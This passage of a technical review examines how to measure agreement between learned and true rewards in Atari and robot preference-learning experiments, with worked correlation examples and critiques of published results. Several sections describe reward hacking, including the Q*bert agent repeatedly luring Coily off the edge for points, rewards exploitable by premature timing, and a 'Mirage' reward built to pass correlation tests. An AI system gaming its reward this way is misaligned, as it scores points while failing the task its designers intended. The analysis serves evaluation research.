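For games A to E, the average true score is 300 and the average learned return is 4. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to −100. The squared deviations add up to 100,000 for the scores and 10 for the learned returns, so the Pearson correlation is $-100/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = -0.1$. Adding game F raises the averages to about 1,083 and 6.67. The products then add up to 62,567, of which F contributes 52,222. Dividing by the new denominator, 64,293, gives a correlation of 0.97.

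For the Spearman correlation, the true and learned ranks of the six games differ by 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 22. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to $1 - 6 \times 22/(6 \times 35)$, or 0.37. For Kendall's correlation, the six games form 15 pairs. The learned reward correctly orders all five pairs that include F but only five of the other ten, so $\tau = (10-5)/15 = 0.33$.

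| Measure | Games A to E | All six games |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.10 | 0.97 |
| Spearman | −0.10 | 0.37 |
| Kendall | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 67% |

This learned reward separates one exceptional game from the rest but is no better than guessing at ranking the others. It would not help an agent that scores between 100 and 500 points learn to reach 600. Exceptional games do occur in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues note that Breakout scores depend greatly on whether the agent discovers how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. A high Pearson correlation on a set that includes a few such games is weak evidence of agreement on the others, and recomputing the correlation without the exceptional games is an easy check.

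The rank-based measures resist outliers because they ignore the sizes of the gaps between returns, but ignoring them is a weakness in other cases. Suppose a different model gives the six games learned returns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1 and its accuracy is 100 percent, while its Pearson correlation is only 0.71. Now suppose an agent can choose a safe plan that always scores 500 or a risky plan that is equally likely to score 100 or 5,000. The risky plan averages 2,550 points, about five times as many as the safe one. But its average learned return is 3.5, against 5 for the safe plan, so an agent that maximises this learned reward will choose the safe plan.

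Kendall's correlation and pairwise accuracy also count misordering two clips worth 10 and 11 points as the same size of error as misordering two worth 10 and 1,000. A useful reward model can therefore score poorly on these measures in a game such as Enduro, where clips often differ by a single point.

Gleave and colleagues turned the Pearson correlation of episode returns into a distance, which they call Episode Return Correlation, or ERC:

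$$D_{\mathrm{ERC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A lower ERC distance means better agreement. It is 0 when the returns match perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The six games above have an ERC distance of 0.12, while the first five have 0.74.

Like the Pearson correlation, ERC is sensitive to outliers. It also depends on where the episodes start. In a simple task with random starting positions, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that differed only by potential shaping, which does not change the best policies.

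### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

All of these measures assume that every stretch has a true return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure for cases where the only standard is a person's comparisons. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, applies a 1945 version of Kendall's correlation that adjusts for ties:

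$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the person's judgement and the reward, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from −1 to 1. The person doesn't have to compare every possible pair, because the formula uses only the available comparisons. The same formula can compare two reward functions, so in Atari the game's score can replace the person's judgements.

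Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. They add a fourth option, a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash, which has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably choose the reverse. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

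Including gambles lets the TAC detect errors in the sizes of gaps, even though it uses only rankings. In the example with learned returns from 1 to 6, comparing the risky plan with the safe one would reveal the mistake, but comparing only single recordings would not.

Tied scores lower the highest TAC that a learned reward can reach in Atari. A neural network hardly ever gives two clips the same return, but game scores tie often, especially in games where most short clips contain no points. Suppose only 10 of 100 pairs of clips have different scores and the learned reward orders all ten correctly. The pairwise accuracy on those ten is 100 percent, but the TAC is $10/\sqrt{10 \times 100}$, or 0.32. For a learned reward without ties, the highest possible TAC is the square root of the share of pairs with different scores. A TAC of 0.3 could therefore be close to the maximum for 25-step clips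 of Montezuma's Revenge and poor for clips of a game that awards points constantly. Reporting the share of tied pairs with the TAC would let readers tell these cases apart.

It is unclear how many trajectories the TAC needs. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but they tested this in a small game on a four-by-four grid, where the agent looks for food and water. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested, in a racing simulator and with up to 400 preferences, how accurately a reward's TAC predicted which agents the evaluator would prefer after training. The TAC was a reliable indicator only when the dataset was large enough, and the main experiments, with at most 40 preferences, were probably too small to benefit. The two results may be compatible, since the grid game is much simpler and a full ranking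 of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. Play varies far more in Atari games than in the grid game, so 12 trajectories are unlikely to be enough.

### How long a stretch to add up

Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards over windows of 25 agent steps, the length of a training clip, and 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play. Agreement sometimes depended on the window length. In Q\*bert, a reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while a model trained on synthetic labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both models aligned well with the score. The pattern was similar in Hero.

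A 1,000-step window contains 40 short windows. Even if a model gives the same reward for covering one tile as for covering two, its total over the long window still reflects how many of the short windows contained progress, which usually rises with the number of tiles covered.

Longer windows improve agreement only under some conditions. The correlation rises when the model's errors cancel out over time. It also rises when play has long good and bad spells, because the spread of true returns then grows faster with window length than the spread of errors. If the points and errors in one short window were both unrelated to those in the next, the two spreads would grow at the same rate and the correlation would stay the same.

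Timing errors are the clearest example of errors that cancel over longer windows. Suppose the agent scores a point at steps 20, 70, 120 and so on, and the learned reward gives the same amount ten steps late, at steps 30, 80, 130 and so on. If the game is divided into 25-step windows, they alternate between containing a point but no learned reward and containing learned reward but no point. The correlation across these windows is −1, even though both rewards total 20 over 1,000 steps.

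A late reward mostly makes learning harder, but an early one can be exploitable. Suppose the learned reward function gives reward when the agent reaches towards a treasure rather than when it picks it up. If every reach in the recordings ends in a pickup, the learned and true returns agree perfectly over long intervals. But an agent trained on this reward could reach for the treasure repeatedly without taking it. Ibarz and colleagues observe that a reward model that is only coarsely aligned with the true reward over short intervals can be exploited this way in games where an agent can take advantage of imprecise timing.

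Experimenters should report agreement over both short and long windows. Short windows show whether the reward arrives at the right moment, and they match the clips that the labeller judged. Long windows show whether small errors add up, and they contain fewer ties.

Long windows also provide much less data. A recording of 10,000 steps yields 400 separate windows of 25 steps but only ten windows of 1,000 steps. Overlapping the windows adds points to the plot but little evidence, since neighbouring windows share most of their steps.

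### Which trajectories to compare

Each coefficient measures agreement on one set of recordings, and a different set can give a different result. Ibarz and colleagues fixed the agent's policy and the reward model at the end of a successful training run, then compared the learned and true rewards on that policy's play. For synthetic labels they chose their most successful run, so those plots show a favourable case. For human labels they had only one run. Because all the plots cover only play that the reward model helped to produce, they can't show how it would score a beginner's play or a strategy that the final agent never tried.

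A single policy can also play too consistently for the test to work. If an agent wins every game of Pong by 21 to 0, all its episodes have the same true return and the correlation is undefined. If it wins nearly every game that way, one or two unusual games determine the result. Measuring returns over shorter windows helps because points are scored at different moments, so the true return still varies between windows.

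Training checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at intervals as it learns, provide a wider range of play. In their robot tasks, Brown and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5 steps over 500 training steps and recorded 1,000 steps of behaviour from each. They trained reward models on only the worst recordings, which for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, meant the bottom 9, 12 or 24, depending on the experiment. They then tested the models on the better recordings. The learned rewards successfully predicted the returns of behaviour that was much better than any in the training set.

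Testing the learned reward on held-out play that is better than the training data is demanding and especially relevant, because an agent that improves on its demonstrations will reach situations they never covered, and the reward must still work there. Testing on held-out play of the same quality shows only that the model has not memorised particular clips. In either case, the experimenter should hold out whole trajectories, because clips from the same game can look almost identical.

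Pooling checkpoints creates a problem of its own. Suppose a beginner, an intermediate player and an expert each play three games.

| Player | True scores | Learned returns | Correlation within player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Intermediate | 110, 120, 130 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 |
| Expert | 210, 220, 230 | 23, 22, 21 | −1 |

The learned reward ranks each player's games in the reverse order of their true returns, yet the Pearson correlation over all nine games is 0.98. The rank correlations are also misleading, at 0.8 for Spearman and 0.5 for Kendall. A reward model could produce this pattern by recognising anything that skilled players do more often, such as reaching a later level with a different background.

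The pooled result has some value, since an agent that starts as a beginner needs a reward that is higher for expert play. But it doesn't show that the learned reward is higher for good games than for bad ones at a given level of skill, which the agent also needs to improve. Colouring the dots by policy and computing the correlation within each policy, as well as across all of them, would test the two properties separately.

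A useful reward model can also look poor on a narrow set of recordings. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. For a reward model trained on preferences, their ERC distances correspond to a correlation of 0.999 on random behaviour but only 0.74 on expert behaviour. An expert's episodes probably have similar returns, so small errors lower the correlation more. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the correlation was again 0.999.

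They also designed a reward called Mirage to defeat such tests. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The expert never goes near that spot, so the correlation on expert behaviour is almost 1. It is 0.998 on random behaviour and still 0.94 on the mixture, which would count as good agreement in most experiments. Recordings can reveal an error only if they include the behaviour that triggers it, and even then a few examples may barely change the coefficient.

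Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour. In their experiments, they partially trained agents on several reward functions and recorded the results. An Atari experimenter could similarly supplement the usual checkpoints with agents trained to survive, explore or collect one kind of bonus. These agents would visit parts of the game that an agent trained on the score might never reach.

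### The coefficient in recent experiments

Several papers from 2026 use the TAC to judge or design rewards, but none tests it on Atari. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, use it as their main measure in three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars. They compute it on 500 trajectories, or 124,750 pairs, from checkpoints of an agent trained on the true reward. They chose it over training agents on each learned reward because training takes a lot of computation in these tasks and finding the best policy is intractable. They also note that the TAC covers the whole ranking of trajectories, while an agent's performance reflects only what the reward ranks highest.

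In one insulin experiment, researchers gave a language model a realistic written description of the goals. When the model wrote a reward function directly from the description, the TAC averaged 0.27. When it used the description to compare imagined outcomes, and the researchers fitted a reward to those comparisons, the TAC averaged 0.85. If there were no ties, the two rewards would have ordered about 64 and 93 percent of pairs correctly. Because the trajectories come from many stages of one agent's training, some of this agreement may reflect differences between stages, as in the example with three players.

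The same paper shows that test data can affect training indirectly. For the experiments with synthetic labels, the researchers fitted a program for judging imagined trajectories to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation. The learned reward wasn't trained on those trajectories, but its labels depended on them. The insulin results above don't have this problem because they used a language model's labels.

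Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, trained rewards for simulated robots from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". With simulated ratings based on the true reward, their method generally produced a higher TAC than competing methods. They also collected ratings from eight people, who often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. A reward model that learned those ratings accurately would match the true reward somewhat less closely, as happens with an Atari model when its labeller penalizes deaths that don't lower the score.

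The coefficient can help people design a reward as well as test one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All of them saw how their reward scored pairs of clips that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few participants its size is very uncertain.

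They then trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the TAC directly. A high TAC on the training pairs is weak evidence for such a model, because the model was trained to increase it. Comparisons held out of training are a better test.

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports several measures of agreement between learned and true rewards on simulated robots. It compares each trajectory's average reward per step, so that long trajectories don't score higher just for being long. The paper's own method had the highest rank correlation, 0.54, compared with 0.40 for a rival method, WM-CLIP. The paper also used each reward to classify trajectories as successes or failures. Every trajectory that its own reward classified as a success was one, but it found only 47 percent of the successes. WM-CLIP found 69 percent, but only 61 percent of the trajectories it classified as successes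 were real ones. WM-CLIP had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines these two measures, at 0.63 compared with 0.59.

Wang and colleagues argue that false successes matter more than missed ones, because an agent will pursue behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly. A correlation coefficient is affected by both kinds of error, so it can't be used to tell which kind a reward model makes. On a scatterplot of learned against true returns, false successes appear in the upper left, where the learned return is high and the true return is low.

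## What published comparisons in Atari found

The main published plots of learned against true returns in Atari come from three papers. Ibarz and colleagues covered nine games in 2018. Two 2019 papers on learning from ranked play followed, with the T-REX paper covering eight games and the D-REX paper seven. None of the three reports a correlation coefficient. They provide scatterplots with short descriptions, such as "reasonably well-aligned", so readers have to judge by eye how closely the returns match.

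### Nine games with labels from the score

Ibarz and colleagues found that rewards learned from synthetic labels matched the score reasonably well in most of their games, especially over long windows. They name Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert as examples.

The reward models in these plots also learned from some labels that did not come from the score. At the start of training, the system paired each clip of the agent's early play with a random clip from an expert's demonstration and recorded the demonstration as better, without checking the points. This added 1,000 labels to the 6,800 from the labelling program. These extra labels can contradict the score, for instance when the expert scores no points in the demonstration clip and the agent scores two in its own. They improved the agent's play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is difficult, but made it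 worse in Breakout, because the expert never tunnelled behind the wall.

Ibarz and colleagues report two general difficulties: preference labels give little information about the relative sizes of rewards, and games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, mostly produce ties.

Frequent ties also make the training loss a poor guide to what the model has learned. Suppose 90 percent of pairs are ties. Each tie adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so the lowest possible average loss is about 0.62. A model that has learned nothing and predicts 50 percent for every pair has an average loss of 0.69, only 11 percent above that minimum. The loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye stayed fairly close to the minimum, but in games with so many ties this is weak evidence of learning, and the scatterplots are better evidence.

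In Enduro, the learned reward correlated highly with the score, but the loss was more than four times the minimum, so here the loss is misleading in the other direction. Ties are rarer in Enduro, which makes the minimum low, so ordinary errors can raise the loss to several times the minimum. If 10 percent of pairs were ties, the minimum would be about 0.07, and four times that is 0.28, still far below the 0.69 of a model that only guesses. Some of the gap may also come from the assumption that one answer in ten is a random click, which prevents the model from giving any answer a probability above 95 percent. Even a perfect model therefore loses about 0.05 on every pair with a clear winner. If the published loss includes this allowance, a perfect model in the same example would have a loss 1.7 times the minimum.

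A learned reward can have a high loss and still correlate strongly with the true score. In an invented example, three clips of clean driving earn 9, 10 and 11 points, and three clips with a crash earn 0, 1 and 2. The model assigns one learned return to all the clean clips and a much lower one to all the crash clips. It correctly orders the nine pairs that contain one clip of each kind and predicts 50 percent on the other six. Its average loss is about 0.28, while the minimum is zero because no clips tie. The Pearson correlation between learned return and score is 0.98. The real Enduro model made similar errors, and the agent trained on it averaged about 1,200 points, compared with 641 for the human demonstrations.

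Ibarz and colleagues also list the scores of agents that used the same algorithm and demonstrations but trained on the true reward.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% |
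| Pong | 19 | 11 | (higher) |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% |

The learned rewards agreed reasonably well with the game score in most of these games, but the agents' scores ranged from 4 percent to more than 100 percent of the true-reward score. The agents' scores are averages, while the plots show only the most successful run, so the scores and plots don't describe quite the same reward models. The agents also imitated the demonstrations, which can keep their scores high even when the learned reward is poor.

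The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Ibarz and colleagues trained some agents without demonstrations and compared them with the 2017 agents, which used a different algorithm. In Enduro, their agent scored 1,600 with 6,800 labels, while the 2017 agent scored 0 with 5,500. In Beam Rider, the 2017 agent scored 10,000 and theirs scored 3,000. Such large gaps in both directions are hard to attribute to the reward model alone.

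### Learning from 12 ranked recordings

Brown and colleagues used Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) to learn rewards from ranked recordings. The method needs no labels while the agent trains. For each Atari game, they partly trained an agent on the true score, saved copies of it along the way, used those copies to record 12 full games, and ranked the recordings by score. Most of the play was mediocre. The best Breakout recording scored 32 points and the best Q\*bert recording 800.

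Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut 6,000 pairs of snippets from the recordings, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good game can contain a dull stretch. They also made sure that the snippet from the better game started at least as late in its game as the other snippet did. This improved the results and encouraged the model to give more reward as a game progresses. In Enduro, agents trained with short snippets scored zero, so they used 2,000 pairs of whole games with most of the frames removed.

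A new agent then trained on the finished reward model for 50 million frames. In principle, the method can produce an agent that plays better than any of the demonstrations, because the model learns what separates good games from bad ones instead of copying the best. In Space Invaders, the screens with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration.

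The scatterplots directly test whether the learned reward extrapolates beyond the demonstrations, because they mark the demonstrated range of scores and include higher-scoring games. A model that had only memorised the 12 recordings could fit the marked range, but its predictions would probably be wrong above it. Brown and colleagues rescaled the learned returns to the range of the scores, so the plots don't show the learned reward's original scale.

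The table lists the published description of each plot beside the agent's score. Each score is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games.

| Game | Plot | Best demonstration | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | accurate | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | accurate | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | accurate | 84 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | accurate | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | accurate | 600 | 1,032.5 |
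| Pong | less correlated | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | less correlated | 13,235 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | less correlated | 800 | 32,345.8 |

In Pong, the model overfitted the weak demonstrations and gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won. The agent played roughly that way, losing by two points on average. In Hero, the agent scored zero. Brown and colleagues attributed this to poor extrapolation and to the complexity of the game, in which the player navigates a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies.

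### The Q\*bert loophole

The agent's Q\*bert score was 40 times that of the best demonstration, although Q\*bert was one of the games where the learned reward matched the true score only weakly. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, chased by a snake called Coily. Brown and colleagues found that the agent had learned to make Coily jump off the edge repeatedly, which earns points. None of the demonstrations contained this behaviour.

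The total score from a repeatable trick depends mostly on whether the agent discovers the trick and how often it repeats it, and much less on how well the learned reward ranks ordinary games. Q\*bert scores also varied widely between versions of the experiment, from 6,869 with recordings of novice human players to 66,082 when people instead of the score supplied the rankings. These scores are poor evidence that the reward model had learned the game, even though all these agents succeeded by raw points. The agent received no reward from the game itself, and in the plot, the learned reward had already failed to follow the score.

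Brown and colleagues also compare their Q\*bert score with the 14,000 points that Ibarz and colleagues obtained using thousands of labels. The loophole makes this a weak comparison of the two methods. Seaquest is a fairer one. T-REX scored 747 there and Ibarz and colleagues' method scored 500, but both scores are very low for that game.

### Rankings made by adding noise

T-REX still needs recordings ranked by a person or by the score. Brown, Goo and Niekum removed this step with D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). They started with ten unranked recordings per game and trained a network to predict the player's action on each screen. This is called behavioural cloning, and the resulting policy plays roughly as well as the average demonstration.

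They then made the cloned policy worse by adding random actions. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it picks a random action on a quarter of its steps. The team recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 to fully random play, and assumed that less noise meant better play. This gave them 100 ranked recordings without anyone looking at the score. They cut these into 40,000 pairs of snippets and trained the reward model the same way as T-REX.

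The method depends on play getting worse as noise increases. Brown, Goo and Niekum checked this against the true score and found that average performance fell almost steadily in all seven Atari games until it reached the level of random play. A single noisier playthrough can still outscore a less noisy one by luck, so some of the labels are wrong.

Their scatterplots combine the original demonstrations, the noisy recordings and games played by agents that had trained longer on the true score. They report "relatively strong correlation" across most tasks but do not rank the tasks. Pooling the noise levels may account for part of this correlation, since a reward model that detected only random movement would still give the noisiest recordings low returns. The games played by longer-trained agents are a better test because they contain no added noise and go beyond the demonstrators' skill.

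The D-REX agents beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games. They failed in Pong, where they averaged −9.5 although the best demonstration had won by 14 points. In Q\*bert the agent scored 22,544 points by using what Brown, Goo and Niekum call a known loophole for almost unlimited points, probably the trick with Coily. An agent that received +1 on every step scored 17,074 in the same game, so an agent can score high there even if its reward model has learned nothing.

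The reported average improvement over the best demonstration in Atari is 39 percent, excluding Q\*bert. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes a 168 percent drop in Pong, where scores can be negative and percentage changes therefore mean little. Without Pong, the average is about 81 percent, and most of that comes from Beam Rider, where the score more than tripled.

### Does agreement predict the agent's score?

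In their T-REX experiments on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues say that the agent surpasses the demonstrations when the learned reward correlates strongly with the true one. They attribute a failure on Ant, a four-legged robot, to weaker correlation. But their plot for Ant comes from the version of the task with the worst demonstrations, where the agent travelled 4.93 units and the best demonstration only 1.56. The agent failed in a different version, with better demonstrations, where it travelled 7.34 units against 54.64. The plot therefore shows weak correlation in a case where the agent succeeded.

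The results from the eight Atari games weakly support that suggestion. The trained agents beat the best demonstration in all five games with accurate plots and in two of the three with weaker plots, failing only in Hero. But a single failure assigned to a game at random would also fall among the three with weaker plots 3 times in 8.

The result looks stronger if Q\*bert, because of the loophole, also counts as a failure. The chance that two random failures would both land among those three games is 3 in 28, or about 11 percent. If Pong counts too, because the agent still lost, the chance falls to 1 in 56, or about 2 percent. Someone who decided what counted as a failure after seeing the scores could therefore reach almost any conclusion. The same researchers also judged the plots by eye, with access to the scores.

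Published coefficients would help, but eight games are too few to settle whether agreement predicts agent score. With eight games, a correlation between the two would have to be above roughly 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about 29 independent cases. The games also differ in difficulty and in how much an agent can improve. Training a few dozen reward models of varying quality on one game, and then several agents on each model, would be more informative.

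Brown, Goo and Niekum approach the question mathematically. They treat the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the screen, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and prove that the agent is certain to beat the demonstrator if

$$J^* - J_D > \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the discounted true return of the best possible policy and $J_D$ is the demonstrator's. The term $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the features the agent encounters differ from those under the best policy, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 200 times the largest error. If the best policy beats the demonstrator by 100 points, the guarantee holds only if the learned reward is within half a point of the true reward at every state, even when $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is zero.

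A scatterplot can't show that this condition holds, because it covers only recorded play and adds up the errors over each game. The condition is also much stricter than necessary in practice, since an agent can beat the demonstrator without meeting it, as long as the errors don't lead the agent towards bad behaviour.

### Evidence from a racing game and simulated robots

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* compares many reward functions that a language model wrote for a racing agent. The researchers measured how closely each one correlated with the reward that human experts had designed for GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent, and plotted this against the new agent's finishing place. The Pearson correlation between reward similarity and finishing place was −0.177. Places are numbered from 0 for the winner, so the negative sign means that closer agreement went with slightly better results,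 but this relationship accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in finishing place.

The system trained 200 reward functions in its main experiment. If the plot includes them all and they were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.31 to −0.04. They were not fully independent, since the language model wrote later rewards by revising earlier ones. The agents in the plot had trained for only a fifth as long as the final agents, so some may have raced badly because they needed more training.

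An Atari score is both the reward that learned rewards are compared with and the measure of success. The experts' reward for GT Sophy does not directly measure racing success. Three of the ten final agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy, so a reward could differ from the experts' version and still be better for racing. Similarity to the reference reward might therefore be more strongly related to performance in Atari.

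In a follow-up, the researchers took two poor reward functions and adjusted the weights of their components until both correlated almost perfectly with the system's best reward. Agents retrained on one improved. Agents retrained on the other finished in better positions but collided more often, and fell short of the performance expected from the best reward.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives a sharper counterexample from simulated robots. On recordings of a hopping robot, with no labelling errors, the paper's own reward model had a per-step correlation of 0.55 with the true reward. A rival model had a correlation of −0.09, yet the agent trained on the rival's reward achieved a higher true return. The paper suggests that learned rewards may train an agent better than the true reward when much of the data comes from an expert. It's also possible that the agent did well by staying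 close to the expert's recorded play, which would make the quality of the reward less important.

A noisy reward can be good enough in Atari too, as it was for the Seaquest agent in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* after the researchers removed the score display.

### Atari papers from 2026

Recent papers on preference learning in Atari mostly report how well the agent plays. In *Themis*, Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026) present software for experiments with human or synthetic preferences and test it on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. They compare agents trained on synthetic preferences with agents trained on the true reward, and argue that the comparison can show whether the learned reward approximates the true one. Results from Q\*bert give reason to doubt this, because agents there scored highly with a learned reward that followed the game score poorly. The software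 already saves the true reward during training, so plotting the learned reward against it and reporting a correlation coefficient would take little extra work.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, learn from a fixed set of recordings and use human labels on five Atari games, for which they give game scores. Their method also shows why a researcher might not aim for high agreement everywhere. They train several reward models and, from each, a function $V$ that estimates how good a trajectory is. They then ask for a comparison of the two trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximise

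$$\left|\bigl(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\bigr)-\bigl(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\bigr)\right|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are two of the models. Suppose one model values the trajectories at 10 and 4, and another at 15 and 9. They disagree about both values but agree that the gap is 6, so the expression is zero and the method has no reason to ask. If the second model had said 5 and 9, the two would disagree about which trajectory is better, and the expression would be 10.

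Yang and colleagues choose questions this way to learn about the best policy instead of refining the reward in situations that don't affect it. A reward model trained on such questions could correlate only modestly with the score over a broad set of recordings and still produce a strong agent. To test this, an experimenter would need to report agreement separately for the play that competing policies produce.

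## Checking whether the learned reward tracks survival time or another shortcut

In most Atari games, better players stay alive longer. A reward model that outputs the same small positive number on every step will therefore give them higher returns, and its returns will correlate with the score. Episode length is a confounder because it tends to rise with both the learned return and the true one, so the two can agree closely even if the model has learned nothing about what earns points. The T-REX and D-REX scatterplots are open to this confounding because they compare whole episodes, while those of Ibarz and colleagues mostly avoid it by using stretches of fixed length.

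### Four players and one that does nothing

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) show how strong the effect can be in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from the same 12 ranked recordings per game as T-REX but produces many plausible rewards instead of one. To test it on the shooting game Beam Rider, they trained an agent on the true score, saved it at four stages, A to D, and averaged its results over 100 games at each stage. They added a fifth policy that never uses the controls, which in Beam Rider lets it survive until the emulator stops the game.

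| Policy | Predicted return | True score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 703.4 | 1,412.8 |
| C | 45.5 | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 |
| D | 57.6 | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | 0 | 99,994.0 |

The paper calls the predictions for A to D "highly correlated" with the score but gives no coefficient, so the correlations here come from applying the Pearson formula to its published table. For A to D, the average prediction is 35.7 and the average score is 1,399.8. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 56,345. The squared deviations add up to 1,090.6 for the predictions and 2,922,417 for the scores, so

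$$\rho = \frac{56{,}345}{\sqrt{1{,}090.6 \times 2{,}922{,}417}} = \frac{56{,}345}{56{,}455} \approx 0.998.$$

Replacing the prediction with the number of steps in the same calculation gives 0.997. A model that output 0.02 on every step, regardless of what was on the screen, would give the four policies returns of 27.5, 28.3, 47.8 and 59.3, and would look almost as good as the real one.

Adding the fifth policy, which is idle, changes the correlation sharply, to −0.13. The averages become 49.1 and 1,119.8. Policies A to D now contribute 41,389 to the sum of products, but the idle policy contributes $53.42 \times (-1{,}119.84)$, or −59,822. The total is −18,433, and dividing it by the new denominator, 144,613, gives −0.13.

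### Where a survival bonus comes from

Some training set-ups add a survival bonus before the reward network has learned anything. D-REX passes the network's output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives the result to the agent as its reward. A network that outputs zero on every screen therefore gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per step.

This problem is well known in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), where a discriminator network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward by resembling the expert. If $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, a common choice of reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, which is always positive. Even a step with a 10 percent chance of being the expert's earns 0.11. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that this form works well in tasks that call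 for a survival bonus, while a form that is always negative penalizes every step and cannot provide one.

In experiments from *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with always-positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment without learning the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, agents ended them sooner but succeeded less often. The direction of the bias can also depend on the implementation. On the paired diagnostic tasks in *DERAIL*, two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when every step gave +1 and did worse than random when every step gave −1, while a third had the opposite bias.

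According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, an agent can solve some standard control tasks with a learned reward that is correct only in sign. It cites a result in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without any expert demonstrations. By default, the library blocks several methods, including learning from preferences, from training on tasks where episodes vary in length.

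### Equal-length windows

The simplest check is to compare stretches of play with the same number of steps, so that a constant per-step bonus adds the same amount to each. For Bayesian REX, a rough version of this check is to divide the published averages by the average episode lengths.

| Policy | Beam Rider: learned reward per 1,000 steps | Beam Rider: points per 1,000 steps | Seaquest: learned reward per 1,000 steps | Seaquest: points per 1,000 steps |
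|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 350 | 22.5 | 314 |
| B | 16.1 | 498 | 24.2 | 374 |
| C | 19.0 | 765 | 24.9 | 388 |
| D | 19.4 | 872 | 24.6 | 392 |
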